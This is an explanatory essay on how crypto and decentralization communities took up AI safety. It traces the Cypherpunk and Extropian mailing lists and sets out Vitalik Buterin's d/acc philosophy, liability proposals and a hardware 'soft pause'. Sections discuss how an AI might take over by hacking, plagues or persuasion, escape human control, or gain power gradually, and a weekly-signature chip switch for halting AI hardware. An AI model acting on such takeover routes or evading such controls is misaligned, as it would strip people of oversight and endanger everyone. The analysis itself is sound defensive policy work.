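# How crypto and decentralization communities have taken up AI safety

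## What the two communities are and where they met

Since about 2023, people who build and fund blockchains have developed their own response to the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Part of it is a philosophy called d/acc, in which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls for speeding up technologies that protect people and distribute power. The rest is more practical work on new ways to fund safety research, AI networks that no single company runs, and cryptographic tools for checking AI systems. The AI safety community, which is older than any blockchain, fears many of the same outcomes. It has tended to look to research laboratories and governments for solutions, while blockchain developers look to mathematics and systems that nobody owns. In the 1990s, some of the people who designed Bitcoin's forerunners argued about superintelligent machines on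 the same email lists as the founders of AI safety.

### Blockchains, tokens and smart contracts

A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep and that no single party can alter alone. An earlier form of digital money relied on a bank instead. Hal Finney described it in *Protecting Privacy with Electronic Cash*, published in the futurist magazine *Extropy* in 1993. Each digital banknote is a string of characters with a bank's digital signature on it. Anyone can copy the string and try to spend the note twice, so the cryptographer David Chaum gave each note a serial number. When a shop sends in a note, the bank checks that nobody has deposited that number before it credits the shop. The number is also changed as the customer withdraws the note, so the bank cannot tell who spent it. This gives the customer privacy, but everybody still depends on the bank to keep an honest list of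 deposited numbers and to stay open.

A blockchain replaces a bank's private record of payments with one that everybody can copy. In Bitcoin, which began running in 2009, computers compete to solve a costly puzzle, and the winner adds the next batch, or block, of payments. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so changing an old payment means redoing the puzzle for that block and every later one, faster than the rest of the network adds new blocks. Ethereum now uses deposits instead of puzzles. Participants lock up money and lose some of it if they sign conflicting versions of the record. Both systems rely on economic protection, which holds as long as nobody controls too large a share of the computing power or the deposits.

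A token is a tradable unit on such a record, and people use tokens as money, rewards or voting rights. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves funds by fixed rules. The computer scientist Nick Szabo proposed the idea well before blockchains existed. In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1996) described the vending machine as a primitive ancestor. It takes coins and hands over goods without a shopkeeper, and it is safe so long as the till holds less than a break-in would cost. Szabo wanted to build other promises into hardware and software so that breaking them becomes expensive. He called these contracts smart because they do more than paper ones can, and added that "no use of artificial intelligence is implied." Szabo's papers directly inspired Ethereum's programmable blockchain, according to Early Days of Ethereum's *smart contracts*. The fixed rules can also be a drawback.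 *Smart Contracts*, an article at Libertarianism.org, points out that when something happens that the programmers did not foresee, there is no law or precedent to fall back on unless they wrote a procedure for disputes into the code.

People in the crypto tradition ask of any arrangement who is in a position to abuse it, and whether they could do without that person. Szabo accepted that some contracts need an intermediary or an arbitrator, but advised getting the most out of such people while "minimizing exposure to them". Finney's reasons for avoiding trusted operators were more political. He replied to those who wanted new privacy laws that governments enforce such laws badly and tend to exempt themselves, and he doubted that the US tax service would ever give up matching databases. Three decades later, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, makes nearly the same complaint about AI law. He expects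 that any government's safety rules will, by default, exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it.

### What AI safety people worry about

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a history on the discussion site LessWrong, traces the worry that AI might not do this back to Samuel Butler in 1863. It also includes Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots ordered to serve people and guard them from harm carry out the order in a way their makers never wanted, interfering in every part of human life and lobotomizing those who resist. In 1959, the mathematician I. J. Good added a concern about speed. A machine that is good enough at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people might have no time to correct a mistake. Good later called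 this an "intelligence explosion".

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future, for example if people survived but lost control to machines for good. Yudkowsky (2001) turned this worry into a design question in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, asking what goals and architecture an AI would need to be benevolent.

A good deal of AI safety work is still technical research of that kind. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has followed the field from its beginnings, lists 28 approaches that people have tried or proposed. They include training models on human ratings of their answers, examining the computations inside a model to learn how it works, and building safeguards meant to hold even if the model is working against its users. He thinks few researchers called early for a halt to AI development because doing so required believing that none of the 28 would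 work in time.

Other parts of the agenda are closer to ordinary public safety. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with building a biological weapon, and lawmakers try to make such tests compulsory. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety testing from developers who spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million adapting one. Some proposals would limit computing power. Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialized chips, and chips are physical objects, so a government could require owners to register them and prove where they are.

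Much of this requires an authority that can inspect, license or forbid. Readers of Szabo would see relying on such an authority as a risk that good design keeps small.

### The mailing lists

In *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities*, Tim May recalled that he and several others formed the Cypherpunks in 1992 to make concrete some of the abstract ideas that people kept presenting at conferences. Their slogan, "Cypherpunks write code," meant that people who want privacy should build it instead of waiting for permission. The Extropians mailing list, started a year earlier, belonged to transhumanists, many of them libertarians, who hoped that technology would lengthen life and raise intelligence. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* covers about 130,000 messages from 2,000 authors over some eight years. Subscribers had agreed to keep the early discussions private, so there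 is little public evidence for the first half of the 1990s.

In the surviving records, the same few people appear in both communities. Finney was an early Cypherpunk and wrote for *Extropy*, the transhumanists' magazine. Szabo also wrote for both groups. In a September message, Szabo (1995) told the Cypherpunks that smart contracts would reduce dependence on law enforcement, and mentioned a forthcoming article for *Extropy*. According to *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai posted to the Cypherpunks from 1994 to 1998 and to the Extropians from 1997 to 2003. Robin Hanson, now an economist, published in *Extropy* in 1992 and was replying to Finney on the Cypherpunks list two years later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, an early organization for AI alignment, came from the transhumanist side. In *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) introduced the Extropians to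 a stranger by email, explaining that the other members had talked about doing so but that the concept of "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them.

People also discussed AI there. In September 1998 Hanson organized a two-week debate on the Singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the moment when greater-than-human intelligence takes over the course of events. Finney remarked that in one of Vinge's novels the cause seems to be a merging of human minds. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re*, answered that enhancing people takes years and has to begin in infancy, while a self-improving AI avoids that delay. He wrote, "In real life, I expect the Singularity to occur due to AI." In Finney and Hanson (1998), an exchange from the same debate, Finney feared a "social shear" much like the argument over AI a quarter of a century later, with some people pushing ahead as fast as they could,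 others hanging back, and still others trying to hold society together.

Dai combines the two traditions more completely than anyone else. In 1995 he released Crypto++, a free library of encryption code, and in 1998 he published b-money, a scheme in which pseudonymous people could pay each other and enforce contracts "without outside help". He now says that AI risk was his motive for Crypto++, and that he was the first to argue for pausing AI because of the technical difficulty of making it safe, on a mailing list in 2004. He is recalling that motive years later, and he describes it with a recent phrase, "defensive acceleration". But there is some evidence from the time. While discussing another Vinge novel with May, Dai observed that encryption that relies on the enemy having limited computing power can't be trusted when nobody knows how much power the enemy has (Dai 1995, *A Fire Upon the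 Deep*). Since one of the first people to call for a pause in AI was also an inventor of cryptocurrency, it is hard to treat the two outlooks as natural opposites.

Of the ideas that moved between the groups, prediction markets are the easiest to trace. In his *Extropy* article *Idea Futures*, Hanson complained that experts and pundits gain too little from being honest and careful. He proposed a market in claims. For example, a bank sells a pair of coupons for one dollar. One pays a dollar if a person lands on Mars by 2020, and the other pays a dollar if nobody does. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank runs no risk. People then trade the coupons separately, and if the Mars coupon sells for 23 cents, its price implies a chance of about 23%. Anyone who thinks that is too low can buy the coupon, which pushes the price up, and will make money if they are right.

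Gambling laws kept Hanson from trying this with real stakes. A group of *Extropy* readers and their friends in Calgary built a play-money version on the web instead, announced it to the Extropians in September 1994 and had more than 600 members by the following April, according to Ars Electronica's *Idea Futures*. Smart contracts later let people hold the stakes without a bank, though someone must still judge whether the predicted event took place. Buterin counts the growth of prediction markets among d/acc's successes.

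Finney had suggested that readers issue digital endorsements, so that an unknown writer could arrive with a reputation that others could verify. In *Pseudonyms and Reputations*, Hanson (1994) liked the idea of experiments but thought the hard part was the social problem of deciding whose endorsements should count, and for how much. He told the Cypherpunks that such questions were "pretty much independent of cryptography" and feared that technical people would keep preferring software and math problems. Blockchain projects that try to stop one person from posing as many voters are still working on the problem he described.

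The circles drew apart after 2000. Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, and Finney joined him there, according to Finney and Alexander's *Dying Outside, Part 1*. LessWrong grew out of that blog and became the main forum for people worried about AI. Bitcoin and LessWrong both appeared in early 2009, and two years later LessWrong's members, including Dai, were discussing the currency as an investment. The Bitcoin white paper cites b-money, but Dai said that he had only described similar concepts and that Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, had reached the idea independently, according to Bitcoin Archive's *Wei Dai clarifies his connection to Bitcoin and begins mining* (2011). His account is a reason to be careful about tracing one project to another, since the people overlapped much more than the projects did.

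### Four groups within crypto

By the 2020s, "crypto" was an industry with millions of users. No group speaks for the whole industry, and its members want quite different things on AI.

Supporters of d/acc accept that AI could end in catastrophe and want to build defences against it without handing control to a central authority. Accelerationist investors, some of whom use the label e/acc, think AI should advance as fast as possible and see most safety regulation as the threat. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm with large investments in both crypto and AI, is the best known of these investors. The two camps also differ in ordinary politics. According to the summary on Fortune's *Vitalik Buterin* page, Buterin warned people in July 2024 against choosing candidates by their stance on crypto alone, just as Andreessen Horowitz was turning to Donald Trump.

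The people who build token-based AI networks pay strangers in tokens to supply computing power, data or models, and their usual complaint about AI is that a few companies own it. Buterin does not think this position is enough, though it can sound like d/acc. He argues that many enthusiasts for "decentralized AI" give too little attention to defence, and that spreading AI widely does not address the danger that humans as a whole lose power to it. Another group funds public goods, which benefit many people whether or not they pay, such as open-source software. These funders are interested in how to give money away, and AI safety is one of many causes on which they can test their methods. Many people belong to more than one of these groups.

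Buterin's essays are the fullest statement of any of these views, which is why they come up so often in discussions of crypto and AI. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, Roberts (2023) called him a public intellectual, a label few others in the industry would get. He also openly draws on ideas from the AI safety side. In *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin bashes ultrawealthy for buying ‘wasteful zero sum crap’*, Locke (2022) reported that he wants to make the world more like "dath ilan", Yudkowsky's fictional parallel Earth. But he speaks only for himself, and accelerationist investors would reject much of what he says.

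### Zuzalu

In 2023 Buterin brought several of these groups together at Zuzalu, a temporary town of about two hundred people in a Montenegrin resort that ran from 25 March to 25 May. According to Lifeboat's *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*, he paid for a substantial part of Zuzalu, whose fields included AI, crypto, longevity and new kinds of political community. *Why I Built Zuzalu* (Buterin, 2023) explains the format as a compromise between a conference, which gathers thousands but lasts a week, and a shared house for programmers, which lasts for months but holds perhaps twenty. About a dozen inviters chose the first guests, and the organizers also sent an application form to Ethereum developers, biotech and longevity researchers, and "European rationalists", the European branch of the LessWrong tradition.

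The residents tried out cryptography in their own daily lives. A team wrote Zupass, an identity system that let people prove they lived at Zuzalu without revealing which resident they were, and sign in anonymously to a polling application. It relied on zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The prototype was clumsy, but daily use improved it until Buterin found it easier to use than many older blockchain applications. Other hopes from the crypto world were largely unmet, as few people paid for things in cryptocurrency and nobody even considered governing the town through a blockchain.

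Zuzalu was a lopsided meeting of crypto and AI safety. Buterin concedes that the Ethereum community dominated, and his account of the two months contains almost nothing about AI. The subject did come up, since he later published a chart from Zuzalu showing widely different estimates of when advanced AI would arrive. He defended the guest list by arguing that diversity means "building bridges" between groups that would otherwise ignore each other, and the evidence is better by that measure. In November 2024 Ethereum's developer conference held a full day on d/acc, with talks on biological defence, computer security and decentralized AI. The conference archive lists Robin Hanson, who had presented the idea of betting markets to readers of *Extropy* 32 years earlier, among the speakers on the closing panel (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, 2024, *d/acc closing panel*).

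## Buterin's case for defensive, decentralized technology

Buterin first set out d/acc in *My techno-optimism*, an essay published in the last week of November 2023. He was responding to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, had published a month earlier in praise of technology and markets, and to the attempt that November by the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. The OpenAI affair bothered him because five people had made a momentous decision based on secret information. He complained that far too many plans to save the world give a small group that kind of power. In January 2025 he answered his critics in a second essay, *d/acc*.

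The "d" in d/acc stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, and "acc" is short for acceleration. "Differential" comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members use "differential technology development" to mean speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Buterin tells effective altruists that d/acc is a rebranding of their idea, with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

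### A good trend with one exception

Buterin begins with a chart of life expectancy over the past century. The two world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips, but the gains from better food, sanitation and medicine are far larger. He therefore considers any delay to technology seriously harmful, and says he argues for exceptions "with a heavy heart".

Technology has also caused harm, but Buterin thinks people have often repaired it with later technology. London's air is far cleaner than in the Great Smog of 1952, and the ozone layer is recovering. But people had to decide to make these repairs. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, and solar panels became cheap after decades of public concern about the climate had led engineers and funders to work on them. Buterin doubts that the pursuit of profit alone will lead people to the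 right technologies, which is his main disagreement with Andreessen.

Buterin makes an exception for AI because it may be more like the arrival of a new species than like the printing press. A superintelligent system could pursue any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off. Humans use resources and might switch it off, and nobody knows how to make a machine care about people reliably in unexpected situations. Buterin cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5 to 10% on average. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with roots in effective altruism, he put the chance of an outcome that bad at 8 or 9%.

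Buterin takes the danger of dictatorship just as seriously. The Chinese proverb "The sky is high and the emperor is far away" means that even a despot can't watch everyone. AI could remove that limit. OpenAI served more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin fears that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people control a whole country. An army of robots also would not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers sometimes do.

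Even if humanity avoided both extinction and tyranny, people might end up as the pets of kindly machines that make all the important decisions.

### Mountains and steppes

Buterin's political argument for d/acc starts from geography. Switzerland leaves many decisions to its cantons, settles major questions by referendum, and stayed independent while Nazi power surrounded it. Buterin credits shrewd politics but also the mountains, which make the country hard to invade. He told 80,000 Hours that people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered, and he thinks such conditions lead to the kinds of government that everyone regards as dystopian.

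Buterin argues that when attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may never step down. Small communities can look after themselves if defence is easy, so they have less reason to submit to anyone. Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defend, given the available technology. Geography also affects this balance, as the Alps do by helping defenders. People can't change geography, but they can choose among inventions, and Buterin wants them to choose ones that favour defence.

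Buterin's historical evidence is thin. He offers a handful of cases, among them island trading nations and the highland peoples of Southeast Asia, and doesn't look for counterexamples. He does supply one when discussing the proverb about the emperor, where he observes that places beyond the reach of a central power can fall to local strongmen who steal and oppress. Mountains protect these strongmen too, so the examples make it plausible that easy defence helps a free society survive, but they don't show that it makes a society free.

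Defence also requires less agreement than punishment. Buterin once proposed that a donation scheme for Ethereum projects should let people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many people hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it much harder to act together against harm than to reward good work. Defensive technology avoids some of those arguments. For example, a country that can make vaccines faster has less need to argue over whom to confine.

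### Four fields of defence

Buterin divides defence into physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Within physical defence, he is wary of weapons because, he told Wiblin, someone may start building them to help Ukraine and a year later find a very different war going on in Gaza. He prefers equipment that helps people get by when supply chains fail, because he expects such failures to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion, and he would like villages to have something similar for electricity and food. Starlink is an awkward model for decentralization, though, because its users don't need local cables but do depend on a single company.

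The simplest biological defence is clean indoor air. In the interview, Buterin imagined a virus that kills 45% of the people it infects and spreads from each of them to 18 others. Air filters or ultraviolet lamps might clear the virus from a room in a minute instead of an hour, and he guessed that this could cut the 18 to nine or lower without anyone having to obey an order. But an outbreak in which each case leads to nine more would still grow very fast. In the simplest epidemic model, a vaccine that fully blocked infection would have to reach eight in nine people to stop it, compared with 17 in 18 without the cleaner air. So Buterin also wants early detection, home tests and quick vaccines. Balvi, a fund that began with a gift of meme tokens to him, pays for such work on condition that the results are open source.

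Cyber defence covers attacks where any reasonable person would agree on who the attacker is, such as the theft of a password. Buterin hopes for programs that find every bug. Attackers would have them too, but developers could run them before releasing code, leaving no bugs for attackers to find. A related method, formal verification, proves mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never paying out the same coin twice.

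This argument is about the long-term outcome, and in the meantime much old software would have nobody to repair it. Encryption could also fail because of weaknesses in the cryptography itself, not just coding mistakes. In October 2026 Buterin warned that advances in AI could weaken the cryptography behind digital assets, private messages and blockchains, according to Ishtiaque's *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (2026).

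Information defence deals with scams, fakes and disputed facts, where people disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, the system that lets users of the social network X attach corrections to other people's posts. Volunteers vote on the notes, and an algorithm looks for those that appeal to people who usually disagree. In simplified form, it tries to explain each vote as

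vote ≈ user's friendliness + note's helpfulness + (user's polarity × note's polarity)

and picks the values that best fit all the votes. Suppose that left-wing users have a polarity of −1 and right-wing users +1. If only the right likes a note, the algorithm can explain the votes by giving the note a polarity of +1, and its helpfulness stays low. If both sides like it, polarity can't account for the votes, so the algorithm has to raise the helpfulness score, and X shows the notes that score highest.

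Buterin checked some of the top-rated notes and found that the method did what its designers intended. A highly rated note corrected the novelist Stephen King, who had posted that Covid was killing over a thousand people a day when that was the figure for a month. The correction suited one political side, but people on both sides accepted it. The system did worse in wartime. During the fighting in Gaza, notes often arrived about a day late, after people had made up their minds, and users complained that large numbers of pro-Russian accounts were getting notes about Ukraine taken down.

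### Closing the routes to a takeover

In *d/acc*, Buterin connects these fields to AI by asking how an AI would take over the world. It might hack our computers, which calls for cyber defence, or release an engineered plague, which calls for biological defence. It might also persuade people to trust it or distrust one another, and he prescribes information defence against that.

Buterin wants the world to be able to survive an untrustworthy AI, while most technical safety research tries to make the AI itself trustworthy. His approach is attractive because it doesn't depend on solving alignment. An air filter removes a virus whether a rogue AI, a terrorist or a careless laboratory released it. Even if fears about AI prove unfounded, people will still have safer computers and fewer respiratory infections.

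The three defences are not equally strong. Wiblin suggested in the interview that machines may be able to defend against other machines, because a programmer can patch a software flaw almost as soon as somebody finds it, but people can't be patched that way. Buterin answered that people will need their own machines to mediate between them and the world, much as some crypto wallets already warn a user who is about to send money to a known scam. Protecting people from persuasion in general is harder, because an attacker only has to find words that work, while a defending program has to tell manipulation from honest argument. People disagree about where that line is.

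Buterin's list also leaves out a route that he describes in *My techno-optimism*, where he predicts that societies that let machines decide will outcompete those where humans insist on control. Power would then pass to AI through many ordinary decisions by companies and governments. The four fields offer little help with this because there would be no hacking, plague or deceit to defend against.

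### What goes wrong when an element is missing

Buterin defends the combination in d/acc by considering what happens when people drop part of it. He grants that supporters of decentralized AI who neglect defence might still prevent the particular dictatorship they fear. But he argues that if attack remains easy, there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking charge by offering protection from it.

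He also doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check. If two systems both double in ability every year, one that starts out twice as capable as the other stays twice as capable. But if more capable systems also improve faster, that ratio grows each year, and a small early lead can turn into dominance.

Buterin disagrees with people who would accept central control for the sake of safety, because the central authority could itself be the source of danger or could be wrong. He cites the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He also thinks the public would refuse to trust such an authority with AI. In November 2023 he ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would prefer to have a single group monopolize advanced AI or have everyone wait ten years for it. A majority chose the delay in every poll, whether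 the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body, and in seven polls the margin was at least two to one. The voters were whoever happened to see his posts, so the results reflect opinion in and around the crypto world more than public opinion.

A third group favours decentralized defence but would slow technology down in general. Buterin thinks this would give up enormous benefits and couldn't last, because unless a government is totalitarian, whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. He admits that restraint has worked in some cases, such as the spread of nuclear weapons, but doesn't think it can work forever. That leaves room for temporary measures, and in the same essay he says he could accept legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved too weak, a soft pause, meaning an ability to cut the world's available AI computing power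 by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

### From tools to a merger

Defensive technology might keep humans alive and free for some time, but Buterin expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually unless a world government can police every small group that has a few graphics chips. He proposes that humans become part of the superintelligence so that they don't end up as its pets.

Buterin's proposed path begins with AI that works as a tool. He may go through twenty rounds of erasing, rewording and redrawing to get the picture he wants from an image generator, and he would like developers to build for that kind of collaboration instead of for machines that act alone. Later, eye tracking and brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals directly between a brain and a machine, could cut the delay in each exchange from seconds to milliseconds. People might then enhance their brains biologically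 and eventually upload their minds to computers. Buterin wants open-source developers to lead this work because he doesn't want large companies holding the code that reads people's thoughts. He also thinks the programme gives engineers something to build, when the main message they hear from the AI safety movement is to stop.

Wiblin objected that someone who wanted to cross the Atlantic as fast as possible wouldn't build an aircraft around a live bird, since the bird could only slow it down. He said the same competition that pushes people to adopt AI would push them to remove the human from the hybrid. Buterin answered that intelligence, unlike flight, isn't easy to specify. Human minds evolved for complicated social life, he said, and today's AI learns from huge amounts of text and video that humans made, so in a sense engineers are already building the aircraft around the bird.

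His reply explains why human thought is useful now, but not why a machine that has already learned from it would still need a living partner. Buterin conceded that in the longer run competition might select even against consciousness. The merger is the least secure part of d/acc, yet d/acc relies on it to address the gradual loss of control that the defensive technologies don't.

### Objections

The criticism of the first essay that Buterin found most compelling came from the AI safety community. It held that half a century would be enough time to build all these defences, but that if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there is no time to refit the world's buildings and rewrite its software, so somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. In 2024 Buterin said that his own estimates ranged from five years to 500, and that work on long-term defences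 makes sense even if time is short, because a delay would give people time to build them. He also thought AI progress had slowed over the previous year. It has since been much faster, which makes the objection stronger.

By January 2025 Buterin had largely accepted it. He treated a five-year timeline as a possibility to plan for, admitted that his first essay had offered little beyond "vague appeals" against building risky forms of superintelligence, and added liability and the soft pause to his proposals. He calls both stopgaps, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. He also expects AI to speed up the building of defences. So on a short timeline, d/acc (defensive acceleration) depends on some deliberate slowing.

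Another problem is that people can repair damage only if they survive it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) begins a talk on superintelligence with an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a blast of six megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the world could learn from the error. People had decades to respond to smog and the ozone hole. They might get no second try against a hostile superintelligence, which Buterin himself writes "may well leave no survivors".

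Buterin's best answer is that defences can be in place beforehand. He told Wiblin that secure computers would rule out disasters in which an AI hacks its way to power. Whether defences hold also depends heavily on how much AI capability grows with computing power. If each increase in computing power brings a smaller gain, an escaped AI would be only somewhat cleverer than the systems still under human control, and humans could make up the difference with far more machines. They would lose that advantage if the gains didn't shrink. In either case, people would be relying on defences they had never tested against such an AI.

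Defensive tools can also help an attacker. A program that helps developers find bugs can also help thieves find them, and a brain-computer interface that gives a person more control could let somebody else read or alter that person's mind. Buterin accepts that his categories have fuzzy edges, but argues that people still find "freedom" a useful word even though they disagree about its boundaries.

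Wei Dai raised a broader version of this worry. He expects AI to speed up research in every direction, and a single line of research that leads to an unstoppable weapon may be enough to destroy civilization. For example, if twenty lines of research each had an independent 95% chance of turning out safe, the chance that all twenty would be safe is about 36%.

Buterin denied in the interview that attackers gain the overall advantage whenever one field favours them. Cannon made castles useless, he said, but other inventions favoured the defender, and it isn't clear that war as a whole is now easier for attackers than it was a thousand years ago. The comparison is weak because there is still no reliable defence against nuclear weapons, and attackers have been deterred mostly by fear of retaliation. His argument works for dangers that other technologies can offset, but a weapon capable of killing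 everyone would need its own defence, ready before the weapon was used.

It is still unclear whether a culture of building only defensive technology could last. Buterin told Wiblin that when he recommends something to the Ethereum community, perhaps 10% of the response is people changing their behaviour and 90% is people redescribing what they were already doing. Some people who call themselves d/acc openly say that they focus on offence. A critic can also apply Buterin's argument against a slowdown to d/acc itself. If cheats always get ahead, those who build profitable and dangerous technology will outpace those who hold back.

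He replied that every ideology has this weakness, and that good slogans need "teeth" when used by people who believe in the goal. Some evidence suggests that a shared norm can change behaviour without a law. Ethereum's developers worried that too much of the network ran on Prysm, one of several programs used to take part in it, and a deliberate effort cut its share from above 70% to under 45%. But the people who run Ethereum all lose if the network fails, while companies racing to build AI can profit from risks that fall mostly on others. d/acc therefore probably needs money and law as well as good intentions. Buterin now proposes both, through liability rules and new ways of funding public goods.

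### Who has taken it up

The first essay pleased people who agreed on little else. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval. Two days after it appeared, Nielsen (2023) praised it in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* for bringing together ideas that people usually set against each other. Buterin thinks it helped that he took the fear of a world dictatorship as seriously as the fear of extinction. However, praising the essay was easier than changing plans, and each camp could find its own view in it.

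The most concrete early result was a programme at Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses. Its co-founder Matt Clifford, who had co-led the first AI Safety Summit for the British government, called defensive acceleration one of the most important ideas in the world. In 2024 the firm invited applicants who wanted to build defensive technology. It paid their living expenses for 12 weeks while they looked for partners and ideas, in return for an option to invest $250,000 in the resulting company. It then spent another 12 weeks preparing them to raise money in London or San Francisco. Entrepreneur First called the programme "def/acc", which leaves out the decentralized part of Buterin's idea. Buterin wants the central technologies to be open source, and he complained in 2025 that the leading projects in most d/acc fields were proprietary, which companies that must repay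 investors are unlikely to change by themselves.

Buterin introduced the d/acc day at Devcon, Ethereum's 2024 developer conference, with a ten-minute talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024). The day's programme extended to brain technology, longevity and physical resilience, and he was pleased that specialists from such different fields seemed to enjoy one another's work. His account is evidence that d/acc can bring people together, but he was not a neutral observer, and a day of talks doesn't show how much defensive technology the participants went on to build. The term has spread within crypto, and imToken, a digital-currency wallet maker, explains it to customers on its support site.

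Buterin has continued to apply d/acc to AI itself. In February 2026 he objected to the phrase "work on AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental tasks). The phrase implies that AI is a single technology to speed up, while d/acc depends on choosing which kinds to build. That December he argued that safety shouldn't rest on one laboratory's lead over its rivals, and called for distributed defences and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

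## Liability rules and a pause switch in AI hardware

Buterin designed his two measures, legal liability and the soft pause, around what he thought was wrong with SB 1047, the safety-testing bill that California's governor vetoed. The bill would also have made developers liable if they took too little care. Many opponents called it a threat to open-source AI, but Buterin disagreed in *d/acc* because even Llama 3, an open model from Meta, was probably below the bill's $100 million threshold. That defence is weaker now, because the newest open-weights models cost more than $100 million by 2026, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), an essay on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten.

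Buterin himself complained that the bill fitted the AI of its day too closely. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a state-of-the-art model for $6 million. Newer models such as OpenAI's o1 did more of their computing after a user had asked a question, and a limit on training costs doesn't count that computing. Other laws based on training have similar gaps. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes how a developer could train a "teacher" model above a legal limit, never release it, and use it to train a smaller product that stays below the limit.

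Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and he expects governments to exempt them from safety laws. He therefore looked for rules that new technology would not quickly make obsolete and that governments could not easily waive for themselves. Liability rules would hold up well as technology changes, but governments could easily exempt themselves.

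### Who would pay for the damage

Liability rules let people who suffer harm sue whoever is responsible. Lawmakers must decide who that is, but they don't have to predict what dangerous AI will look like.

Buterin thinks holding users liable creates the best incentives, because they decide what to do with an AI. Someone who has to pay for an AI's actions will want a tool that keeps checking what its user intends, which is the kind he wants companies to build. Companies would also have less reason to keep their models secret, watch their customers or shut out whole countries. However, many users have little money, and some are anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI developer is large enough to sue, so developers would still want to sell products that help customers avoid lawsuits. He accepts that somebody with more money should share the responsibility.

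Deployers, who run a model as a service, can block dangerous requests, and developers can change the model itself. Both usually have more money than a single user. If a model's weights are open, there may be no deployer to sue, and the developer can't control what strangers do with the model. Buterin isn't very worried about this because he expects the most powerful models to be closed. He suggests a "tax" on control. People may build things they don't control, but anyone who keeps control must use perhaps 20% of it for public purposes. One drawback is that a company could then reduce its duties by publishing a dangerous model that it can never recall.

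His most unusual proposal is to make people liable if an AI takes over their equipment while causing a catastrophe. For example, a laboratory would owe damages if an AI broke into its machines and used them to make a virus. Everyone with a server or a DNA synthesizer would then have a reason to secure it and to build the defences that d/acc calls for. But a small clinic could not afford the large damages that a cloud company could, and courts would be punishing the victims of a break-in.

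None of these defendants could pay for the worst outcomes. Suppose a company worth $1 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only $10 million, a thousandth as much. And if an AI killed everyone, no one could sue. Liability can encourage precautions against smaller accidents, and some of those precautions would also help against larger ones. But Buterin concedes that liability doesn't reach militaries or anyone else above the law.

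### How the soft pause would work

If Buterin became convinced that liability rules were too weak, he would turn to the soft pause to give humanity an extra year or two at a critical moment. He argues that a year in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. If AI hardware were registered, governments could order the owners to turn it off. Buterin also describes a more advanced version that builds the switch into the hardware.

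Manufacturers would put a trusted, tamper-resistant chip in all new industrial AI hardware, but not in laptops or phones. Every week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, would each issue a digital signature. The chip would check the signatures and let the hardware run for another week. If any signature was missing, the hardware would stop.

The same signatures would work on every device in the world, so a government couldn't renew its army's chips and let everyone else's lapse. The three bodies might still pass the signatures to a favoured user in secret. To prevent that, the trusted chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, where anybody could copy them. Buterin treats this step as optional, but without it the rule against exemptions depends on the signers' honesty.

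The 1 to 10% of computing power left during a pause would be in consumer devices and other hardware outside the scheme. Buterin accepts this because he doesn't want anyone to put kill switches in laptops or coerce small countries. He also hopes the nuisance of going online every week would discourage governments from extending the scheme to consumers.

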